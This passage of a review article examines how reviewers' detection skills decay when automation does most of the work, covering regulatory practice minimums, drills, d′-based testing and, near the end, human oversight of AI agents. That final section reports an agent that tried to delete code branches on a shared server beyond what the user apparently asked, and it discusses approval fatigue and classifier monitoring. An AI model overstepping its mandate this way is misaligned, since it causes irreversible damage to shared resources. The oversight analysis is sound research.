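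An employer could copy the idea by hiding the software's flags for part of each shift and asking reviewers to judge unsorted messages. Ten minutes would give little practice, because someone who reads 400 messages in a 40-hour week reads ten an hour, or fewer than two in ten minutes. Since the two experiments gave conflicting results on short spells, the employer should also check whether reviewers do better after the flags return, not only while they are hidden.

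### What regulators require

Regulators of dangerous work require recent practice rather than leaving it to the employer's discretion. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the rules for nuclear reactor operators in *Licenses* (as of August 2026) and the rule for airline pilots in *Pilot qualification* (as of July 2026).

| | Reactor operator | Airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
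| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days |
| Can a simulator count towards it? | The rule mentions only shifts | Yes, if it is advanced enough |
| To return after falling short | 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction | Three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, who must certify the pilot as proficient |

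The operator's minimum comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. An operator gets no practice at handling emergencies on an uneventful shift, but every operator must also pass an operating test each year and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years.

The standard programme lists 27 operations and faults. Operators must practise 12 of them every year, including starting and shutting down the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or of electrical power. They must practise the other 15 every two years, including responding to a broken steam line and to control rods that will not move. They can practise for these accidents on a simulator that behaves like their own plant and has similar controls. Operators who do badly in an evaluation go through a faster retraining programme. A plant may design a different programme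 if the regulator approves it and the training is based on a systematic analysis of the job.

The requirements for returning to work also address different problems. An operator's 40 hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the shift handover procedures, which mainly update the operator on the plant's current condition. A returning pilot must handle a simulated engine failure on at least one take-off and make at least one landing from an instrument approach in the poorest visibility in which the airline is authorised to land. The ordinary minimum of three take-offs and landings requires neither, so a pilot who has missed the minimum must show more than one who has just met it, although airline pilots also have separate training and checks.

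Doctors who read mammograms have to meet minimums too. US regulations require them to have read at least 960 examinations in the past 24 months, and the UK's screening programme has long required at least 5,000 a year.

These rules may change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it was revising its regulations on operators' licences, and in July 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for reactors (NRC, 2026). It has already completed separate rules for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Plants under those rules must base operators' initial training on a "systems approach", which starts from an analysis of what the job involves (eCFR, *Training, examination, and proficiency program*). Some of the new plants must use the same approach for both initial and continuing training (eCFR, *Generally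 licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*).

### Does counting practice secure skill?

The regulations give no reasons for these numbers. The section on airline pilots dates from 1978 and the one on reactor operators from 1987, though both have been amended since. Both are older than the large meta-analyses of skill decay, which provide no evidence that skill becomes safe at three landings or seven shifts. The experiments on refreshers don't either, because none compared people just above a legal minimum with people just below it.

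Counting practice by calendar quarter can also leave long gaps. An operator could satisfy the rule for two quarters by working five 12-hour shifts in the first week of January and five more in the last week of June, more than five months later. The pilots' rule avoids this by counting landings over the preceding 90 days, but a pilot can still make all three landings in one day and none for the next three months.

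Pilots can also meet the minimum without practising the skill that is fading. The rule for airlines doesn't specify how much of each take-off and landing the pilot must fly by hand. eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, which covers charter flights, requires the captain to have made three take-offs and landings as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls". Even these hand-flown take-offs and landings would not exercise the navigation and diagnosis that gave experienced pilots the most trouble in the simulator.

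The American minimum of three landings in 90 days is probably too low to maintain manual flying skills. In the study by Haslbeck and colleagues, long-haul first officers landed about seven times per 90 days and still flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, though the aircraft they flew may explain some of the difference.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited a rise in manual-handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who learned to monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Its rule did count landings, but a pilot might have made those with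 a great deal of automatic help.

The mammography minimums have a different weakness, because nearly all the images doctors read to meet them are healthy. In the hospital that Evans and colleagues studied, about 0.3% of screening cases were cancers. At that rate, a doctor who read 480 examinations a year, the American minimum, would see one or two cancers. A doctor who read 5,000, the higher minimum, would see about 15. The higher minimum provides much more practice at recognising cancer, but American radiologists who read more examinations did not find a larger share of cancers.

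A minimum-practice rule can still be worth having. It stops people from returning to a dangerous job unprepared after a year away, and an inspector can check it from a logbook. It also forces employers to pay for some practice, even when excellent automation makes that look like a waste of money. But Gan and Gan argue that such rules should ensure people can detect cases unaided at a stated level, and that counting course hours doesn't show whether they have learned anything.

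The rules for reactor operators come closest to this, because they combine a minimum number of shifts, rehearsal of rare emergencies and a yearly test. If an employer of message reviewers copied only the shift minimum, it would leave out the parts that deal with rare cases. Someone who reads 400 messages a week would easily meet any such minimum, even if they hadn't seen a serious threat for a year.

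### Drills, simulators, rotation and supervised return

An employer who wants reviewers to practise on serious cases can choose among several methods, which preserve different things.

| Method | What it mainly preserves | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short drill | Recognition of known kinds of serious case | An hour or so a month, plus time to prepare cases | Reviewers know that serious cases are coming |
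| Simulator | The whole task, including investigation and response | Building it and keeping it up to date | It contains only the problems that somebody has thought of |
| Rotation into a busier post | Experience with real and varied serious cases | Weeks away from the usual post | A suitable post may not exist |
| Supervised return | Knowledge of current conditions and procedures | A colleague's time | It begins only after the practice has lapsed |

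Short drills take the least working time. Suppose a message reviewer spends an hour a month judging ten conversations, five of them serious, and then discussing the answers. The reviewer would see 60 serious cases a year in 12 hours of practice, or 0.6% of a 2,000-hour working year. If one message in 10,000 is serious, the same reviewer would see about two a year in ordinary work. Short drills are the sensible place for most employers to start, because they resemble the monthly practice that worked for the nurses and have reviewers do the task itself.

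A drill is unlikely to help reviewers who have come to require too much evidence before they report a case. They expect serious cases in a drill, so they may readily report a threat there but pass over the same one in ordinary work, where threats are rare. Test cases planted among their usual ones are better suited to this problem.

A simulator can also include the work a reviewer does before and after recognising a serious case. Pilots who use a simulator to meet the 90-day minimum must fly it as they would an aircraft, and may not use the feature that moves them straight to a convenient position. A simulator for message reviewers should likewise show the whole conversation, including the dull parts, in the software they normally use, so that they have to find the important lines themselves. It should also let them look up the account's history and decide whom to call.

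Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues in which medical simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. Gan and Gan caution, however, that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. An employer can reduce this problem by regularly adding new cases, including some that went wrong elsewhere, but this makes the simulator more expensive to run.

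Rotation exposes people to real cases rather than designed ones. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from the short-haul pilots and the radiologists who also did diagnostic work. Neither group was randomly assigned to its post.

Rotating reviewers through a busier post adds experience only if they join a team that handles cases from other services, such as a specialist threat unit. Twenty reviewers who each read 20,000 messages a year will together meet about 40 serious ones if the rate is 1 in 10,000. If the employer sent all of these to a single desk and the reviewers took turns there, each would still see only two a year on average. In a specialist unit where 10% of messages were serious, a reviewer who read 400 a week would see 160 serious ones in four weeks. That would take up 8% of a 50-week working year, and the reviewer might come back with a criterion that suited the busier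 post.

Supervised return is the natural choice for someone who has been on leave or in another job. An experienced colleague can tell a returning message reviewer what has changed, such as users' slang and the rules for contacting the police, and can catch early mistakes. But supervision in an ordinary queue provides almost no practice on serious cases. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer would read 400 messages and have about a 4% chance of seeing a serious threat. The employer should therefore add some past cases to the week, much as the regulations add an engine failure to a returning pilot's take-offs.

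Waiting to retrain reviewers until they have lost the skill is also risky, because serious cases may arrive before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an organisation that loses 10% of its checking ability each period and needs four periods before new training takes effect. To stay at the required level until then, it has to start at 1.372 times that level, since three successive losses of 10% bring 1.372 down to 1. An employer who plans to rely on retraining therefore needs reviewers who, when practice stops, are better than the job requires.

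## How can lost skill be measured before a real case exposes it?

To keep reviewers more skilled than the job requires, an employer needs to know how skilled they are, and it can rarely learn this from real cases in time. Suppose a reviewer sees four genuine cases a year. If they catch 84% of genuine cases, they have a 50% chance of catching all four (0.84⁴). If their hit rate has fallen to 69%, they still have a 23% chance (0.69⁴).

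The employer would need about 45 genuine cases, which would take 11 years to accumulate, to have an 80% chance of noticing that fall and only a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting a reviewer whose skill had not changed. Even this estimate assumes that someone eventually discovers every miss.

Breast screening has the same problem, although cancers are far more common than serious threats. In *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (2014), Burnside, Lin and colleagues calculated how many mammograms a radiologist must read before anyone can judge their results. They set the minimum acceptable rate at 2.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, which 90% of American radiologists exceed. A radiologist with the median rate of 4.4 per 1,000 would have to read 2,770 mammograms, finding about 12 cancers, before anyone could be 95% certain that they met the minimum. The average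 American radiologist reads 1,777 mammograms a year.

Reading 120 mammograms was enough to measure the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests. An employer can therefore find out within weeks whether a reviewer escalates too many cases, but may need years to find out whether the reviewer misses too many.

Burnside and colleagues also followed four radiologists for three years. Two had a year below the minimum detection rate, but all four clearly met it when the researchers combined the three years. Combining years makes the rate more reliable but less informative about current skill, since two good years can hide a bad third one. If one in 10,000 messages is serious, a reviewer who reads 20,000 messages a year would take six years to see 12 serious cases.

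### Do people notice their own decline?

Asking reviewers whether they are losing their skill would be much easier than testing them, but their answers may be unreliable. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who work with an AI assistant may not notice the loss. Someone who has given up a task altogether knows they are out of practice, but a radiologist with an assistant still reads images every day and gets good results, so nothing suggests that their own contribution has shrunk. The argument is plausible, but the article is theoretical, and Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

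There is better evidence that people fail to anticipate forgetting. In *Predicting One's Own Forgetting* (Koriat, Bjork and colleagues, 2004), 60 students studied word pairs and estimated their chance of recalling each one. One group expected a test immediately, another the next day and a third a week later. On average, the immediate group predicted 52% recall and achieved 53%, while the one-week group predicted 54% and achieved 18%. Students could still tell which pairs they were more likely to remember. A reviewer might likewise know which kinds of case are hard without realising that their performance on every kind will fall.

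People predicted forgetting accurately when Koriat and colleagues asked them to estimate recall after several different intervals. An employer may therefore get a more realistic answer by asking reviewers how well they would do after one, six and 12 months without practice than by asking how good they are. However, these predictions were about word pairs, and noticing a loss that has already happened is a different task.

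Experienced professionals don't always know their current performance either, even when they receive regular statistics on it. *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?* (Yee, 2012) reports a survey of 174 American radiologists by Andrea Cook and colleagues. Although 96% said they received audit reports, only 19% accurately estimated their false-positive rate, compared with 74% for their cancer detection rate.

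*Competency of novice anesthesia residents in performing trans thoracic echocardiography* reports a trial of heart ultrasound training that measured both skill and confidence, with only 25 doctors in each group. Six months after the course, skill scores had fallen by 10% in the group trained on a simulator and by about 5% in the comparison group. Confidence had fallen by 7% in the simulator group and 15% in the comparison group, so the group that lost more skill lost less confidence. But the simulator group was still more confident and slightly more skilled. Confidence may therefore be a better guide to who is more skilled than to how much skill anyone has lost.

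AI assistance makes self-assessment harder because people see the quality of the joint result but not of their own contribution. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies of reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, help from a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

None of these studies measured a loss of skill in experienced reviewers and then asked them whether they had noticed it. The evidence shows that an employer shouldn't rely on self-assessment, but it doesn't show that reviewers are always unaware of their decline.

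### Testing reviewers without the software

Gan and Gan propose measuring the skill directly. For a message reviewer, their method would work like this:

1. Define the kind of serious case the reviewer must catch, and what information would remain if the software failed.
2. Collect new cases whose answers other people have established independently. If real serious cases are too rare, plant known ones among cases that somebody has checked.
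3. Ask the reviewer to judge some cases with the usual software and others without it.
4. Count false alarms as well as misses, and calculate d′.
5. Repeat the test with new cases after different lengths of time, and record how much practice and training the reviewer had in between.

The calculation turns round the formulas for hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2.

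Reviewers' scores with the software on are a poor measure of their skill without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. Their performance with AI overestimated how well they later did without it. In the last phase, people who had asked for help gave 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so this difference doesn't show that the help made them worse.

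Turning the software off doesn't completely isolate skill, because people may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people had AI help with 12 fraction problems and then lost it. They then solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had help. An employer should record which cases reviewers skip and how long they spend on each one, because a reviewer who rushes through the test may have lost patience rather than skill.

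The timing of the test matters too. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to tell real news items from fakes in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, then judged new items alone. From the first session to the last, accuracy after the discussion fell by 15.3 percentage points, while accuracy before it fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. They suggest that part of the larger fall came from fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot. A test of lasting skill should therefore come before people start work with the software.

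This experiment also shows why hits and false alarms should be measured separately. Almost all the decline was in spotting fakes, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If fakes are the target, this means hits fell while false alarms stayed about the same. Sensitivity (d′) therefore fell, and a stricter criterion for calling an item fake can't alone explain the result. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether accuracy would have fallen without it.

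### How many test cases are enough?

A reviewer who catches half the genuine cases and wrongly escalates 5% of the clean ones has a d′ of 1.65. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 genuine and 100 clean cases would measure that d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.1.

Such a test can show that this reviewer falls well short of the demanding target of catching 90% of genuine cases at the same false-alarm rate, which requires a d′ of 2.93. The test can't reliably detect the skill lost over a single period in Gan and Gan's simulation, because that loss would lower d′ only from 1.65 to about 1.53.

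When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. An employer whose queue is full of harmless messages can easily find that many, but someone still has to check that they are harmless.

Detecting a decline takes two tests, and each has measurement error. Suppose a message reviewer's d′ falls from 2 to 1.5 over six months. That is roughly the loss the average decay rate for physical skills would imply if training had raised d′ from 1 to 2. If each test has 100 genuine and 100 clean cases and the criterion is zero, the standard error of the difference is about 0.29, so the employer would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant drop. The same tests would very probably detect a fall from 2 to 1.

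Averaging across reviewers measures a change in skill more precisely. If 20 people take both tests, the standard error of their average change could be as low as 0.07, so an employer may learn that the team has declined long before it can tell which members have. Averaging doesn't correct for a second set of cases that happens to be harder than the first. To balance out any difference in difficulty, half the team can take set A first and the other half set B, then swap for the second test.

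At ten messages an hour, a 200-case test takes 20 hours. The employer could save time by scoring the monthly drills it already runs. Five serious and five harmless conversations a month add up to 60 of each in a year, enough to measure a d′ of 2 with a standard error of 0.28. But the result would be an average for the year, so it might hide a recent decline.

### Do test scores predict ordinary work?

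A test score is useful only if it reflects how people perform at work. Britain's breast-screening programme regularly gives its readers sets of 60 difficult cases, about 35% of them cancers. *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* compares 452 readers' scores with their performance at work over three years. Readers who found more cancers in the test also tended to find more in practice, but the correlation was only 0.18.

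Part of the reason is that the real-life figures are unreliable. Each reader in the study had judged at least 4,500 cases as the first of two readers, and on average they found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. At 4,500 cases each, chance alone would make their detection rates vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000. The actual standard deviation was 1.55, so much of the difference between readers may be due to luck, which even a perfect test of skill could not predict.

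The test did identify a weaker group. The 56 readers who scored unusually badly on at least one set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others, and the two groups' recall rates did not differ significantly. A very low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a reviewer, but small differences between ordinary scores mean little.

The mix of cases may affect how well a test predicts performance in practice. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (2017), Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues gave American radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms. When a set contained 15 cancers that were hard to see, hit rates on the test and in practice had a correlation of 0.46 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). When a set contained 30 cancers, the correlation was close to zero.

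This makes it hard to design a test that is both realistic and precise. At a rate of 15 cancers in 109 cases, a test with 100 cancers would need more than 600 cancer-free cases. A reviewer would need nearly two weeks to complete it in one go, so the employer would have to spread the cases over several months.

The setting should stay the same from one test to the next. *Radiologist Self-training* compares mammogram tests taken at clinics and at workshops. In one group, radiologists wrongly recalled 21% of healthy cases at clinics and 27% at workshops, but found about the same share of cancers in both settings. An employer who tested people at their desks one year and at a training day the next could mistake the effect of the setting for a loss of skill.

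### How much skill to keep in reserve

An employer can also use test results to calculate how much skill reviewers need before an interruption begins. Gan and Gan measure capability as d′², minus the d′² of people without the special training. They use squares because, in their model, the d′² values of independent sources of evidence add together. A person with a d′ of 3 and software with a d′ of 4 would together have a d′ of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

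The table shows the earlier example of a 10% loss each period and a four-period wait for new training. The job requires a capability of 1 when the software fails and one, two and three periods later.

| Time since the software failed | Capability if it starts at 1 | Capability if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
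| 3 periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The general formula is:

starting capability = required capability ÷ (share kept each period)^(periods until training counts − 1)

Here that gives 1/0.9³ = 1.372. The required starting capability grows quickly with the delay, and would be 3.19 if training took 12 periods to take effect.

The numbers look less alarming for a message reviewer. Suppose an untrained person has a d′ of 1, the job requires a d′ of 2, and the criterion stays at zero. The required capability is 4 − 1 = 3, so the reviewer has to start with a capability of about 4.1, or a d′ of 2.26. To still catch 84% of serious messages after three periods, the reviewer has to catch 87% at the start. A reviewer who started at 84% would fall to 81%.

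An employer needs a smaller reserve if training is already under way, if reviewers regain skill by working without the software, or if qualified help can arrive sooner. It may need no reserve if it can safely delay decisions until the software is available again.

The 10% loss is hypothetical, and real decay may not be so steady. In Tatel's average figures for the accuracy of physical skills, people lost 22% of their training gain after one month and 48% after six. A steady loss of 10% a month gives almost the same loss after six months (47%) but less than half the loss after one. On Tatel's figures, people who must still meet the required level after three months would need to start at about 1.5 times that level, not 1.372. Tatel didn't measure skill as d′², so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that assuming a steady rate could leave too small a reserve for a short interruption.

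### Why better software can leave weaker people

In Gan and Gan's simulation, people lose 15% of their capability each period unless they practise or train. An organisation knows that its automatic checker will be unavailable 20% of the time, and it chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises the total expected cost of practice, training and missed errors.

The table shows three organisations with different checkers, after a long spell in which the checker has worked. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

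| Checker's own d′ | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

These are outputs of a model with illustrative settings, not measurements of real organisations. They also compare three separate modelled organisations, rather than following a single organisation as it upgrades its checker.

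The organisation with the best checker stops keeping routine work for practice because extra skill hardly helps while the checker works. If it raised its people's capability to the level in the organisation with the worst checker, detection would rise only from 99.3% to 99.9% while the checker worked, by Gan and Gan's formula. With the worst checker, the same improvement would raise detection from 53% to 87%. With no checker, it would raise detection from 21.5% to 75%, but the organisation gives that benefit less weight in its plans because the checker rarely fails.

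This choice can be reasonable, because over the long run the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. When the checker fails, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the worst. An employer who can't accept that has to set a minimum detection rate for failures as well as minimising average cost. In the simulation, requiring people to detect at least half of errors without the checker would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker.

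Accepting more false alarms would also help. If that organisation let its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% when the checker failed, it would immediately detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. An employer who bears only part of the harm from missed errors has even less reason to maintain skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears all of it detects 50%.

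### Testing the model's assumptions

The result depends on people losing skill when they stop working unaided, and the model assumes that work done with the checker's help provides no practice. There is little evidence of such skill loss in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. The decline in that study has other possible explanations, and the Japanese study found no such decline. If assisted work maintains some skill, the model's drop from 75.0% to 21.5% is too large.

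But the simulation may overstate how quickly skill recovers, because it lets new training take effect after one period, whereas the reserve calculation assumes four. If the organisation with the best checker started with the same skill but had to wait four periods, its detection rate would stay at about 21.5% until the new training took effect.

The model also assumes that better software makes human skill less valuable. Gan and Gan show that the opposite can be true when the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3%, as it may be for reviewers of very rare cases. This can happen only while people and software together still miss more than half of errors. Once the software and untrained people can together find at least half, further improvements to the software make skill less valuable again.

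The model treats the person and the software as independent sources of evidence. An employer can check this by also scoring the software alone. If a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and the software has a d′ of 3, together they should reach about 3.6, the square root of 4 + 9. If they reach only 3, the reviewer may be deferring to the software, or both may be relying on the same clues. The comparison works best when the software gives a graded score, because a simple flag omits some of what the software detected.

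Regular tests of the software on new cases from current work can also reveal a failure that nobody has announced. For example, users may adopt slang that the software doesn't recognise, and it may then flag fewer serious messages while appearing to work normally. Its d′ on the new cases would fall, and the employer would know that reviewers had to rely on their own skill.

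## What does this mean for people who oversee AI systems?

The newest reviewers check what AI systems do, or what people write to them. Many supervise agents, AI programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands and changing files. Nearly all the steps are harmless, but a few can do lasting damage. In its engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of some code). The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

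### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Developers could face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, and they accepted 93% of them. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, developers were accepting 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

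Most requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were still using some judgment, though they may only have preferred another approach. To find out how well people reviewed requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them what it measured. In each session, one request was secretly a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

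Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Nobody loses a skill in one session, so skill decay can't explain the difference. Testers' attention could have faded, or they could have adopted a stricter criterion for refusing after dozens of harmless requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two groups may also have differed from the start, since people who click fastest get through the most requests.

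Anthropic's results don't include how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help to separate these explanations. If the testers refused 3% of these commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. These values would suggest that they were poor at recognising dangerous commands and very reluctant to refuse any. But skilled people who approved most requests without reading them could produce the same values. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so an engineer working on a company's live systems might well do better.

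The study supported a change that Anthropic was making to Claude Code. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI program, called a classifier, judges risky actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Claude then usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once. Kai doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time" but still reviews work that affects other teams.

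Auto mode puts users in the position Bainbridge described, because they get the cases the automation couldn't handle and little routine practice. They may not have lost much practice, though, because approving 97% of requests at a glance involves little of the effort that makes practice useful.

### Reading flagged conversations

Other reviewers read conversations that software has flagged, and may have to decide whether to call the police. Flagging makes serious cases more common in the reviewer's queue, but they can still be rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is serious, and the software flags 90% of the serious ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 serious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. About one in 112 flagged conversations would be serious, which is close to how rare tools were when volunteers searching for them missed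 30%. The other ten serious conversations would never reach a reviewer.

Even when someone recognises a serious case, the organisation may not act on it. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the province sued OpenAI, alleging that the company flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the shooting but failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies those claims.

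If the allegations are right, somebody at OpenAI recognised the danger, and the failure came afterwards. The case therefore shows why an employer should measure each stage of the process, though it isn't evidence that reviewers' judgement fades. If reviewers recommend calling the police in 84% of genuine cases and managers approve 70% of those recommendations, the police hear about only 59% of genuine cases. An employer who saw only the final figure might retrain reviewers who didn't need it. Recording each recommendation separately from the final decision would prevent that mistake.

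### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using AI agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's steps and foresee what could go wrong, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgements and tend to accept what the agent proposes. They then get less practice at looking for evidence and working things out for themselves. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, the training may reward plans that are easy to approve rather than plans that deserve approval, which could make the problem worse.

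There is good evidence that overseers stop checking carefully, but the claim that they lose skill rests largely on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues cite older research on automation, the disputed colonoscopy result, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents, they rely mainly on research with developers and personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. These accounts show that some people find the work dull, but they can't show that someone who once caught an agent's mistakes would now miss them even when rested and paying attention. None of the studies of AI oversight described in this section followed the same overseers for months to see whether they caught fewer errors.

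This gap matters when choosing a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues propose many, including breaks, rotation, regular work without AI and planted errors, all of which employers have tried in other jobs. They also suggest that overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This should make them less likely to defer and would give the employer a record of their unaided judgement. Another proposal is to check whether overseers spend less time on each review while approving just as often.

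Mitchell and colleagues treat a missed planted error as direct evidence of degraded judgement, but a tired or hurried overseer would miss it too. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers this way is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts a similar argument into a mathematical model. In its basic version, people learn from the AI's failures and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. To keep their skill steady, they have to engage fully with at least a share h of the cases:

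h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Suppose people lose skill when the AI does the work at a tenth of the rate at which they learn from a case where it fails. They then have to work through half of the cases themselves if the AI fails in 10% of them, and 91% if it fails in 1%. People therefore need more deliberate practice as the AI gets better. For radiology, the model implies that doctors should read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI.

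That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. The model can also let a correct answer teach a fraction κ as much as a failure does:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + φκ(1 − π) + γ)

If κ is one half, the required share is about 15.4% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 16.5% when it fails in 1%. *The Institutional Window* points out that the paradox holds for any κ below 1, but an employer would hardly notice a difference of about one percentage point. So the size of the effect depends mainly on how much people learn by checking work that turns out to be right. This is much the same open question as whether judging harmless cases maintains a reviewer's skill.

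### Shortcuts and missing skills

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they check agents' work. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they used four shortcuts:

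- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They read every line and said the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. They hadn't lost the skill of reviewing Go code, because they had never had it. Another developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because they hadn't written the code and barely understood it. They lacked context, which is also different from losing a skill.

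One developer took no shortcuts, and read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on the developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions in meetings. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts others took as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They interviewed the developers only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgement had declined. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, whereas some agents now work for hours and leave much more to review.

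New overseers may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge had the same fear about the next generation of plant operators. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total.

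The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), which is a central part of overseeing a coding agent. The developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more.

Developers who used the assistant to understand the library scored higher on the quiz than those who let it do the work. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find or check their errors averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may be due more to the people than to how they used it. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment shows how AI can hinder learning, but not that people lose a skill they already have.

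Employers who want to test reviewers without AI may need to check that they aren't using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a strict warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Some people who oversee AI systems worry about losing their skills too. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* quotes an Anthropic employee whose main concern about losing skills was that they would become unable to use AI safely.

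### The price of careful checking

Overseers who keep their skill may still have little reason to use it. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which an employer has to pay more for careful checking as the AI's errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

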